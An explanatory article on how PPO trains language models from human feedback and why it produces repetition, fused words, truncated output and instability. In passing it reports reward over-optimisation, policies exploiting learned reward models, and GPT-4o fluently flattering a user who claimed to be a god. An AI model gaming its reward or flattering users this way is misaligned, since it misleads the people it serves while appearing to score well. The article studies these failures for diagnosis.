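# Repetition and cut-off text in PPO-based RLHF, and pretraining-data mixing as a remedy

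## How PPO trains a language model on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. A model that continues web pages well does not necessarily answer questions well, so developers then use RLHF to train it towards responses that people prefer.

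Much of the early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to models that continued stories and summarised articles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows many kinds of written instructions.

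PPO training can leave a model repeating itself, running words together or breaking off mid-sentence, and it can make the model worse at tasks it handled before. Ouyang and colleagues countered this decline in skill by adding a loss on pretraining text to the objective. Each of these problems arises at a particular point in the training loop.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to produce the SFT model.

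Next comes the reward model, a language model whose output layer produces a single number in place of next-token probabilities. It learns from comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. The loss on those pairs is

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

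Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model, with adjustable weights $\phi$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the labeller would choose $y_w$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

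This formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The score is an imperfect estimate of preference. Their reward models predicted the labellers' choices correctly about 72% of the time.

### One prompt through the loop

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes the four models used in PPO training. The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. The reference model is a second copy of the SFT model and stays fixed, as does the reward model. The value model predicts the final reward from a partial response. It usually starts as a copy of the reward model and is trained alongside the policy.

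Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. The policy draws tokens until it produces the end-of-text token, which marks the response as finished. It might draw "Paris", a full stop and the end-of-text token.

The reward model then takes the prompt and the whole response and outputs a single score, which does not show which tokens were responsible for it. The model also computes an output at every earlier position, but Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that these earlier outputs are almost always negative and not valid as scores, because the training loss uses only the output at the final position.

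From the score the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, a charge for giving the sampled tokens higher probability than the SFT model does. For a whole response the reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same probability under the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. The difference in brackets equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the charge divides neatly among the tokens. The reward at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

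$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $y_{<t}$ meaning the tokens before $y_t$.

Take $\beta = 0.02$, the value for InstructGPT, a final score of 1.50, and some invented probabilities:

| Token | Policy | SFT model | Log of the ratio | KL part | Score | Reward $R_t$ |
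|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.693 | −0.0139 | 0 | −0.0139 |
| full stop | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.105 | +0.0021 | 0 | +0.0021 |
| end-of-text | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.0081 | 1.50 | 1.4919 |

The three rewards add up to 1.480. The policy makes the whole response 2.7 times as probable as the SFT model does, and the penalty for this lowers the total reward by 0.02 from 1.50. The penalty term slightly raises the full stop's reward because the policy gives that token a lower probability than the SFT model does. The log-ratio can be negative for a single token, but not when averaged over the policy's own samples. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the SFT model, which gives the penalty its name. Rewards in real training are also concentrated on one token. In a completion that Huang and colleagues logged, the end-of-text token has a score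 of 4.50 and every other token has only its KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also rewards variety, since a policy that puts all its probability on one answer moves away from a reference model that spreads it over many. In their style tasks, where labellers judged only whether a continuation was positive or vivid, the penalty encouraged the policy to stay coherent and on topic. The right strength has to be found by trial. Huang and colleagues used 0.05, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that runs with a larger, 70-billion-parameter reward model did better with 0.0325 than with 0.05.

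### From rewards to an update

Almost all the reward comes at the last token, but the choice that mattered was probably "Paris". The value model is used to assign credit to earlier tokens. Before each token, it predicts the reward still to come, and the token's advantage is how much better the outcome was than predicted. The update should make a token more likely in that position if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

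Suppose the value model predicts 1.00 before "Paris", 1.30 before the full stop and 1.40 before the end-of-text token. We can judge "Paris" by subtracting the first prediction from the total reward received from that token onward, which gives 1.48 − 1.00 = 0.48. This uses the rewards the response received, but it also credits "Paris" with any luck in the later tokens, and that noise builds up over several hundred tokens. We can also look just one token ahead and subtract the KL penalty on "Paris" from the rise in the prediction, which gives 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. This estimate is less noisy, but its accuracy depends on the value model.

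Generalised advantage estimation combines the two by averaging the estimates from looking one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on to the end, with less weight on estimates that look further ahead. The setting $\lambda$ controls how fast the weights shrink. At 0 only the one-token estimate counts, and at 1 only the full outcome does. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.95, which in the example gives advantages of 0.47 for "Paris", 0.19 for the full stop and 0.09 for the end-of-text token. Neither they nor Ouyang and colleagues discounted later rewards, so the final score counts at its full value however far away it is.

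The value model trains on the same responses, using a squared-error loss that moves its predictions towards the rewards received. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, kept the value model's weights entirely separate from the policy's so that updates to the value model could not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

PPO now changes the policy's weights. Sampling text is slow, so it helps to take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. PPO tracks the difference with a ratio,

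$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it sampled the batch. The ratio starts at 1. The objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta) A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

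$\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the tokens in the batch, and $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and Ouyang and colleagues used the same value.

"Paris" has a positive advantage, so the objective rises as its probability increases from 0.60 to 0.72, where the ratio reaches 1.2. Above 0.72 the objective is flat, and this sample contributes no gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective becomes flat once the probability has fallen by a fifth. The formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so if "Paris" has become less likely despite its positive advantage, the unclipped term applies and the sample still contributes its full gradient.

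Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the size of updates. The average was negative because the unlimited version collapsed on one task. These experiments trained small networks to move simulated limbs, so they show little about language models except that unlimited updates can ruin training.

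Then the updated policy generates new responses and the loop repeats. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses in 500 batches of 512, so each of its roughly 31,000 prompts came up about eight times.

### Two limits that are easy to confuse

Clipping and the KL penalty both discourage the policy from changing too much. Clipping does this relative to the policy that sampled the current batch, which is updated every round, while the KL penalty uses the SFT model, which stays fixed.

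Suppose a token has a probability of 1% under the SFT model and the policy raises it by a fifth in every round, always staying within the clipping range. After 20 rounds, the token's probability is 38%, and clipping has never limited the change. Only the KL penalty accounts for the total shift from the SFT model, and at $\beta = 0.02$ it subtracts about 0.07 points from the reward each time the token appears.

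RLHF's KL penalty is easily confused with one that Schulman and colleagues tested as a replacement for clipping in PPO. Their penalty uses the same mathematics, and they too wrote its coefficient as $\beta$, but it measures distance from the previous policy. It did somewhat worse than clipping on their robotics tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes clipping and RLHF's KL penalty as a double regularisation and notes that clipping often does nothing in practice. If training takes only one gradient step per batch, the policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are identical when the step is computed, so every ratio is 1 and only the KL penalty restrains the policy. InstructGPT split each batch into eight parts and took a step on each, so clipping could act from the second part onwards.

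Neither limit is absolute. Clipping "removes the incentive" to leave the range, as Schulman and colleagues put it, but gradients from other tokens, which share the same weights, can still push a ratio past it. The ratio also measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far outside the range, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. A common token that drops from 0.99 to 0.80 stays inside the range, even though 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) likewise concludes that clipping cannot strictly confine the policy, and recommends a KL term for that purpose.

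A policy can still move far from the SFT model if the reward it gains exceeds the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues trained summarisers with one billion parameters, and in two runs the KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalties were roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points per summary. Both runs still ended with higher total reward after the penalty was subtracted.

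### Three separate failures

Those two runs produced bad summaries. PPO training can fail in ways that need different remedies, so it helps to identify exactly what was wrong with the summaries.

Degeneration is damage to the text itself, such as repeated words, fused words, gibberish, or sentences that stop midway. A reader can see it without knowing anything about the reward. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score rises while quality as people judge it falls. Loss of earlier abilities means that the model gets worse at other tasks it used to do well, such as translation or reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax".

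The literature often treats over-optimisation, degenerate text and worse performance outside the training distribution as one problem. Lambert, for example, defines over-optimisation partly by a drop in performance outside the training distribution and lists repeated text among its signs. The problems do sometimes occur together. The one-billion-parameter summarisers trained by Huang and colleagues wrote whole sentences without spaces between the words, and GPT-3.5, used in place of human judges, preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. To the extent that GPT-3.5's judgments can replace human ones, these models showed both degeneration and over-optimisation.

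Each also occurs without the others. Huang and colleagues print a sample from the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, that keeps returning to the same sentence about being in a relationship with the wrong person and breaks off halfway through another repetition. PPO did not cause this, and the reward model scored the text low, at −6.7, against 2.9 for the PPO model's summary of the same post. Over-optimisation can also occur in fluent text. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, after an update in April 2025, fluently endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce such flattery when it gives more weight to support than to accuracy.

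Ouyang and colleagues observed ability loss on its own. Labellers clearly preferred their plain PPO models' outputs to GPT-3's, and liked them about as much as outputs from the version with the added pretraining loss. But the plain PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French-to-English translation.

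## What degenerate output looks like and how it is detected

Anyone reading a degenerate response can tell that something is wrong, but InstructGPT's PPO training alone produced 256,000 responses, far more than people can read during a run. Developers therefore also track statistics computed from the text or from the policy's probabilities, each of which detects only some kinds of damage.

### The symptoms

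Repetition can involve a word, a phrase or a whole sentence pattern. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from them. After a passage about a song in several languages, the model repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. After one about a failing aircraft, it repeated "We're going to crash." After one about a basketball player, the repetition was less obvious, with sentence after sentence giving a new date and saying he "was named" to some team.

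One of the fused-word summaries from Huang and colleagues began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and ended "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated". The spaces are missing, but the spelling and grammar are fine, and a patient reader can work out the meaning.

Padding is harder to establish. Zheng and colleagues print two answers to a question about a line of verse that calls time "a second hand of love". The SFT model answered in a short paragraph. The RLHF model gave a general explanation, then a numbered list that made nearly the same point three times by advising the reader to appreciate the present, remember that time is precious and remember that life is short. Yet Zheng and colleagues offer their sample dialogues as evidence that RLHF made responses more informative, and some readers would agree.

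A policy can also fall back on one template for many prompts. In separate conversations, the same English-language RLHF model refused to suggest a scam aimed at old people and refused to say where to buy illegal drugs. Both refusals then address the user as someone who is "struggling", with money in one case and substance abuse in the other, and recommend finding support. This is a mild example. Each answer is sensible on its own, and the template becomes visible only when someone compares responses to different prompts.

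The clearest samples of gibberish come from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model without any RLHF. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) shows it continuing a news story about unicorns that speak English. One continuation reports that the animals say "Lunch, marge." Another story, about stranded whales, mentions the migration of a nonexistent creature called the "umidauda".

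Finally, text can stop midway. Huang and colleagues asked a pretrained model to summarise a post about a family quarrel over loud music. The output drifted to a computer problem and ended with "I've been using it for school. I've been using". This sample also repeats itself. Looping text often breaks off because a model stuck in a loop tends to reach the length limit before it produces an end-of-text token.

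### Counting repeated phrases

The usual measure of repetition counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Welleck and colleagues define the score for a response as

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The invented sentence "The flight was late and the flight was late and the flight was late" has 14 words and so 11 runs of four words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, only five are distinct: "the flight was late", "flight was late and", "was late and the", "late and the flight" and "and the flight was". The score is $1 - 5/11 = 0.55$. For runs of two words, five of 13 are distinct, so the score is 0.62. A sentence that never repeats a run of four words scores 0 on the four-word measure.

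On this measure, with $n = 4$, the "Portuguese" continuation scored 0.744 and the crash continuation 0.787. The basketball continuation scored only 0.277, because the dates and team names kept changing. A response that keeps making the same point in fresh words would score 0. Conversely, song choruses, tables and computer code can score high even though they repeat phrases for good reason.

Length affects the score too. If the flight sentence continued in the same loop to 100 words, it would have 97 four-word runs but only five different ones, and its score would rise from 0.55 to 0.95 although the fault is the same. *IFDID* (2022) compared seven ways of choosing words, with 1,500 generated stories for each, and also found that the share of repeated two-word runs depended on the length limit. Scores are comparable only between texts of similar length. Welleck and colleagues used continuations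 of exactly 100 tokens.

Distinct-n, another common measure, divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. For a single response, it is one minus the repetition score, or 0.45 for the flight sentence. It is more useful when calculated over many responses pooled together. Suppose a policy gives the same 14-word answer to 100 prompts, and the answer contains no repetition. Every response has a repetition score of 0, but the pool contains 1,100 runs of four words and only 11 different ones, so distinct-4 is 0.01. Pooling can therefore reveal a fixed template, provided the wording stays the same.

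Neither count detects fused words. The sample from Huang and colleagues contains one space, so a program that splits text at spaces finds two long "words" and no four-word runs. Both counts also miss gibberish, because invented words and random phrases are highly varied.

### Repetition in models without RLHF

Language models repeated text in loops before anyone trained them on human preferences. How often they repeat themselves depends heavily on decoding, the method of choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and looks for the one with the highest total probability. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

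Holtzman and colleagues compared these methods on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters. For each method the model continued 5,000 web pages from their opening paragraphs, writing up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as a loop if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times. They also measured perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

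where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token. A model that gives every token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text predictable.

| Source of the text | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
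| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop about three-quarters of the time. The model also assigned its text much higher probability than human writing. People rarely choose the most probable word for long, so searching for the most probable text produces writing unlike theirs.

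The method in the last row produced the fewest loops, fewer even than human text, but it also produced "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues concluded that such statistics cannot properly measure coherence, and they collected 20 human ratings for each of 200 passages per method. The loop count is also misleading for beam search, where it falls as the search widens largely because the texts get shorter. When the search tracked 64 or more continuations, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately, which left an empty response with no loops to count.

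Welleck and colleagues found the same problem in their Wikipedia model. Under greedy decoding, 44% of its four-token runs were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Fine-tuning the model to avoid repeated phrases cut this to 14%. Perplexity on human-written articles, a standard test of language models, barely reflected the improvement, moving only from 25.6 to 25.4.

Researchers disagree about what causes repetition. Holtzman and colleagues emphasized decoding, while Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) lists several other explanations, and *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read text from images, attributes loops to a combination of training, decoding and the model's internal workings.

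A PPO-trained model that repeats itself may therefore have done so before PPO, or its decoding settings may encourage loops. One such setting is temperature, which sharpens the model's probabilities when below 1 and flattens them when above 1. Holtzman and colleagues found that loops became much more common at temperatures below 0.9, and Huang and colleagues sampled at 0.7 throughout PPO training. Showing that PPO caused the repetition would require comparing the policy with the SFT model on the same prompts, with the same decoding method and length limit.

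Decoding settings can also hide repetition. When Zheng and colleagues compared their finished models with the SFT models, they applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The comparison measured which responses people preferred under that penalty, but not how often either model would have looped without it.

### What the policy's probabilities reveal

During PPO training, perplexity usually refers to the policy's own responses, with the policy's own probabilities. It falls as the policy becomes surer of what it writes. Entropy measures something similar but uses the whole list of possible next tokens instead of only the one the policy drew:

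$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.17.

A sharp fall in either number can mean that the policy has settled into a pattern or that it has learned the answer. Entropy is low when a model correctly assigns high probability to "Paris", but it may be just as low when a policy has learned to leave out spaces and assigns high probability to the fused words.

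The KL divergence from the SFT model helps separate these cases because it compares the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model give the same text. For any response, the average log-ratio per token equals the logarithm of the SFT model's perplexity minus the logarithm of the policy's. Suppose the policy gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.9 and the SFT model gives each 0.3. The perplexities are 1.11 and 3.33, the average log-ratio is 1.10 and the total for the response is 22. If the SFT model had also given each token 0.9, the total would be 0, and although the response might still be a loop, PPO would not have made it any more likely.

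The summaries of Huang and colleagues had at most 53 tokens, so the KL divergences of about 50 and 85 in their two failed runs mean an average log-ratio of at least 0.94 and 1.60 per token, respectively. The policies typically gave their chosen tokens at least 2.6 and 5 times the probability that the SFT model did. KL adds up over tokens, so these totals can't be compared directly with totals for responses of other lengths. For example, a 500-token response with an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token also reaches 50.

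A large KL divergence shows that the policy has changed, but not whether it has improved. GPT-3.5 mostly preferred the human-written references to these two runs' summaries, but its judgments are hard to interpret for models of this size. It agreed with the one-billion-parameter reward models on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. Some of the poor result may therefore reflect a reward model whose preferences already differed from GPT-3.5's before PPO began. The missing spaces, however, are an obvious defect regardless of the judge used.

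### A collapse that reward and loss did not show

Zheng and colleagues looked for warning signs by following a PPO run until it failed. They started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and trained it on Chinese data, with 20,000 prompts to test helpfulness and 8,000 to test harmlessness. The run used a basic version of PPO, without the stabilising changes they later compared.

The policy kept producing particular patterns that the reward model scored unusually highly, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. The two curves developers would naturally check did not reveal the problem, because training loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising. It showed up when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's, and higher reward did not mean better responses.

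Three other curves did change as the reward and the human judgements diverged: the policy's perplexity on its own responses fell, the responses became uniformly longer, and the KL divergence from the SFT model grew. The distribution of reward scores on held-out prompts also kept the same shape while training was stable, then developed a long tail after the collapse. An average can hide such a tail, so plotting the whole distribution is useful. Zheng and colleagues argue that the best policy should appear before the collapse, so the timing of these signs can help in choosing when to stop training.

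The experiment is of limited use for detecting collapse. The researchers found the signs by comparing good and bad policies, and they worked mainly with one model size. Response length and perplexity also shifted in a similar way early in training under every variant of PPO they tried, including the stable ones. They suspected that this was because the reward model favoured a certain style. Longer responses and lower perplexity early in a run are therefore weak evidence of collapse. The evidence is stronger when KL is also rising and sampled responses begin to look alike.

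### Length and missing endings

Average length is the easiest statistic to record, but it can rise for several reasons. Huang and colleagues found that their PPO models wrote longer summaries than their SFT models, and that GPT-3.5 generally chose longer summaries. When they compared summaries of the same length relative to the human-written reference, PPO still beat SFT at every length, so length alone did not explain its advantage. The unit of length also matters, because a summary with fused words can have a normal number of characters and tokens but only two words.

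A program can detect truncation by measuring the share of responses that reach the length limit without an end-of-text token. If the limit is low, this share includes good long answers as well as runaway ones. The measure also misses responses that end with the token in the wrong place, such as halfway through a sentence or after a phrase has been repeated ten times.

Measuring the share of unfinished responses from the SFT model before PPO begins helps show which stage causes them. Huang and colleagues warn that the common shortcut of also using the end-of-text token as padding in the training data can leave the SFT model unable to end its summaries. If the share is already high at the first PPO step, the problem comes from the SFT stage, but if it starts low and climbs, something in PPO training is likely the cause.

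### Repetition in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reports of repetition have continued with models trained by newer methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems through long written reasoning. In the description published with the model, DeepSeek listed "endless repetition", poor readability and language mixing among its faults, but gave no figure for how often the repetition occurred.

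R1-Zero was trained very differently from InstructGPT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and started from a pretrained model. It replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value model. GRPO samples several responses to each question, 16 in this case, and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The reward came from fixed rules that checked whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

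A model can repeat itself endlessly after reinforcement learning even without PPO or a learned reward, as R1-Zero did. That does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the repetition. The pretrained model may have repeated itself too, and the rules rewarded correct answers in the right format whether or not the reasoning was readable. R1-Zero became much better at what the rules rewarded, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

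DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL divergence measured only the change since the last replacement and would have been a poor guide to how far the model had moved overall. Repetition counts are also harder to interpret for models that reason at length. In one sample, R1-Zero writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and then reworks the same equation from the beginning. An n-gram score treats this as repetition, although rechecking a step can help catch a mistake.

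DeepSeek dealt with the faults partly by filtering the R1-Zero responses it used to train R1, the successor model. It kept those with correct answers and a readable format, using automatic checks for repetition and mixed languages. During R1's training it also rewarded the share of words written in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek still advises users of the finished R1 models to keep the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Holtzman and colleagues had found both problems in GPT-2, which looped when the temperature was too low and became incoherent when sampling was too free.

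## Where the PPO update becomes unstable

PPO can damage a policy even when the reward is accurate. Each update relies on estimates of which tokens contributed to the reward, how much to change each token's probability, and how far the policy has already moved. Researchers have traced failed runs to errors in each of these estimates, although few of their experiments varied just one factor at a time.

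### A single score at the end of a long response

Generalised advantage estimation carries the reward model's single score back from the last token and multiplies the score's direct weight by $\lambda$ at each step. With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, the score keeps 60% of its weight ten tokens from the end, 0.6% at 100 tokens and practically nothing at 500.

The missing weight goes to the value model's predictions. If they are accurate, this does little harm, because information about a good answer reaches the early tokens through predictions at later tokens. But the value model often learns from targets calculated with the same $\lambda$. Its target for an early token then consists almost entirely of its own predictions at nearby later tokens, so its errors can persist for a long time.

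*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem at ByteDance in models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value model, so that it learned directly from the final reward at every position, and used a lower $\lambda$ for the policy, whose updates suffer more from noise. With the value model's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, accuracy on a mathematics competition was 34.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.90, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1.

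### A value model that starts out wrong

Developers usually start the value model as a copy of the reward model. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on open-source training software, describes this as a stable starting point, but Yuan and colleagues found it unstable for long reasoning.

A reward model's outputs before the end of a response are not valid scores, and they tend to be lower the less complete the response is. When these outputs serve as value predictions, they rise through the response, and each rise counts as evidence of an unexpectedly good token. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.03 at each of 100 tokens. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the first token gets an advantage of about 0.60, and a token five steps from the end gets 0.14. Neither advantage reflects the token's quality, but the update favours the early token much more strongly.

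In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the policy's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. The reward could not explain this, since a program gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues blamed the biased advantages. They tested value pretraining, which freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the value model on their final rewards before PPO begins. The bias shrank, and the responses no longer collapsed in length.

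They used a model with 32 billion parameters, trained it on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and some artificial ones, and tested it on the two most recent years of the competition. With 8,000 tokens of context, single-attempt accuracy was:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pretraining | 29.4% |
| PPO with value pretraining and separate $\lambda$ settings | 41.9% |
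| GRPO, which has no value model | 35.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher score comes from runs with 16,000 tokens of context. In the results table for that length, the full method scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. In a separate test, the score rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150. The published scores include no run with separate $\lambda$ settings but without value pretraining, so it is unclear how much the separate settings would help on their own.

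Zheng and colleagues found a much weaker effect in a chat model. They started the value model either from the reward model or from the SFT model with a new output layer, and training converged to similar results. Pretraining the value model mainly reduced fluctuations early in the run. Chat responses are far shorter than the reasoning that Yuan and colleagues studied, so the bias has fewer tokens over which to build up. The collapsed chat policy also wrote longer responses, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw outputs get shorter.

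### Advantages with extreme values

A token's advantage multiplies its gradient, so an advantage of 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as an advantage of 1 does. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, because it leaves the gradient unchanged until the probability ratio reaches the clipping limit.

Extreme values are likely because reward scores have no common scale across prompts. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, note that an excellent answer to one prompt might score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100. Developers usually correct for this by normalising the scores, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They often also clip the result, replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself.

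Zheng and colleagues recommended normalising rewards with an average and standard deviation carried over from earlier batches. When Kutalev and Markoff tried this on their own models of 7 and 29 billion parameters, training "often diverged suddenly". They got much better results by normalising the advantages within each batch.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation caused trouble later in training. Once the reward stops rising, the advantages in a batch may lie between −0.01 and 0.01, mostly because of noise, and the division stretches them to around −1 and 1. The updates stay as large as before but no longer have a useful direction, and the model slowly deteriorates. Kutalev and Markoff therefore monitored benchmark scores and stopped training when they began to fall.

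It is hard to tell why the two groups disagree about reward normalisation. Kutalev and Markoff updated small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and their reward model judged the SFT model's responses poorly. In seven of ten kinds of task, the reward model did worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response.

### Reused samples and high learning rates

Each extra gradient step on the same responses moves the policy further from the one that generated them, but the evidence that heavy reuse destabilises training is weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early assistants with one, two or four passes over each sample and found that more passes typically made training more stable.

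In an extreme case, Zheng and colleagues calculated the probability ratio as if every response had come from the reference model. Training fluctuated only in its later stages. Adding a KL penalty made training even steadier but produced a worse final policy.

The evidence against high learning rates is clearer. The learning rate scales the whole update, including any error in the advantages. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) normally trained at 1e-6, and two of their mathematics runs collapsed at 3e-6 and 1e-5. Ouyang and colleagues' plain PPO runs also diverged at the higher rates they tested. Zheng and colleagues used 5e-7 for the policy and 1.65e-6 for the value model, and raised both gradually to those values over the first tenth of training.

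### Rounding errors in the probability ratio

Training software usually stores numbers in 16 bits to save memory and time. The most common format, BF16, covers a wide range but keeps few significant digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. PPO is sensitive to this rounding because it compares probabilities that are often nearly equal.

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran PPO on all 15 combinations of five models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, and three collections of text. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, BF16 could produce probability ratios above one million in the first steps. Clipping does not limit the effect of these ratios when the advantage is negative, because PPO then uses the unclipped term. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of one million, that term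 is −1,000,000.

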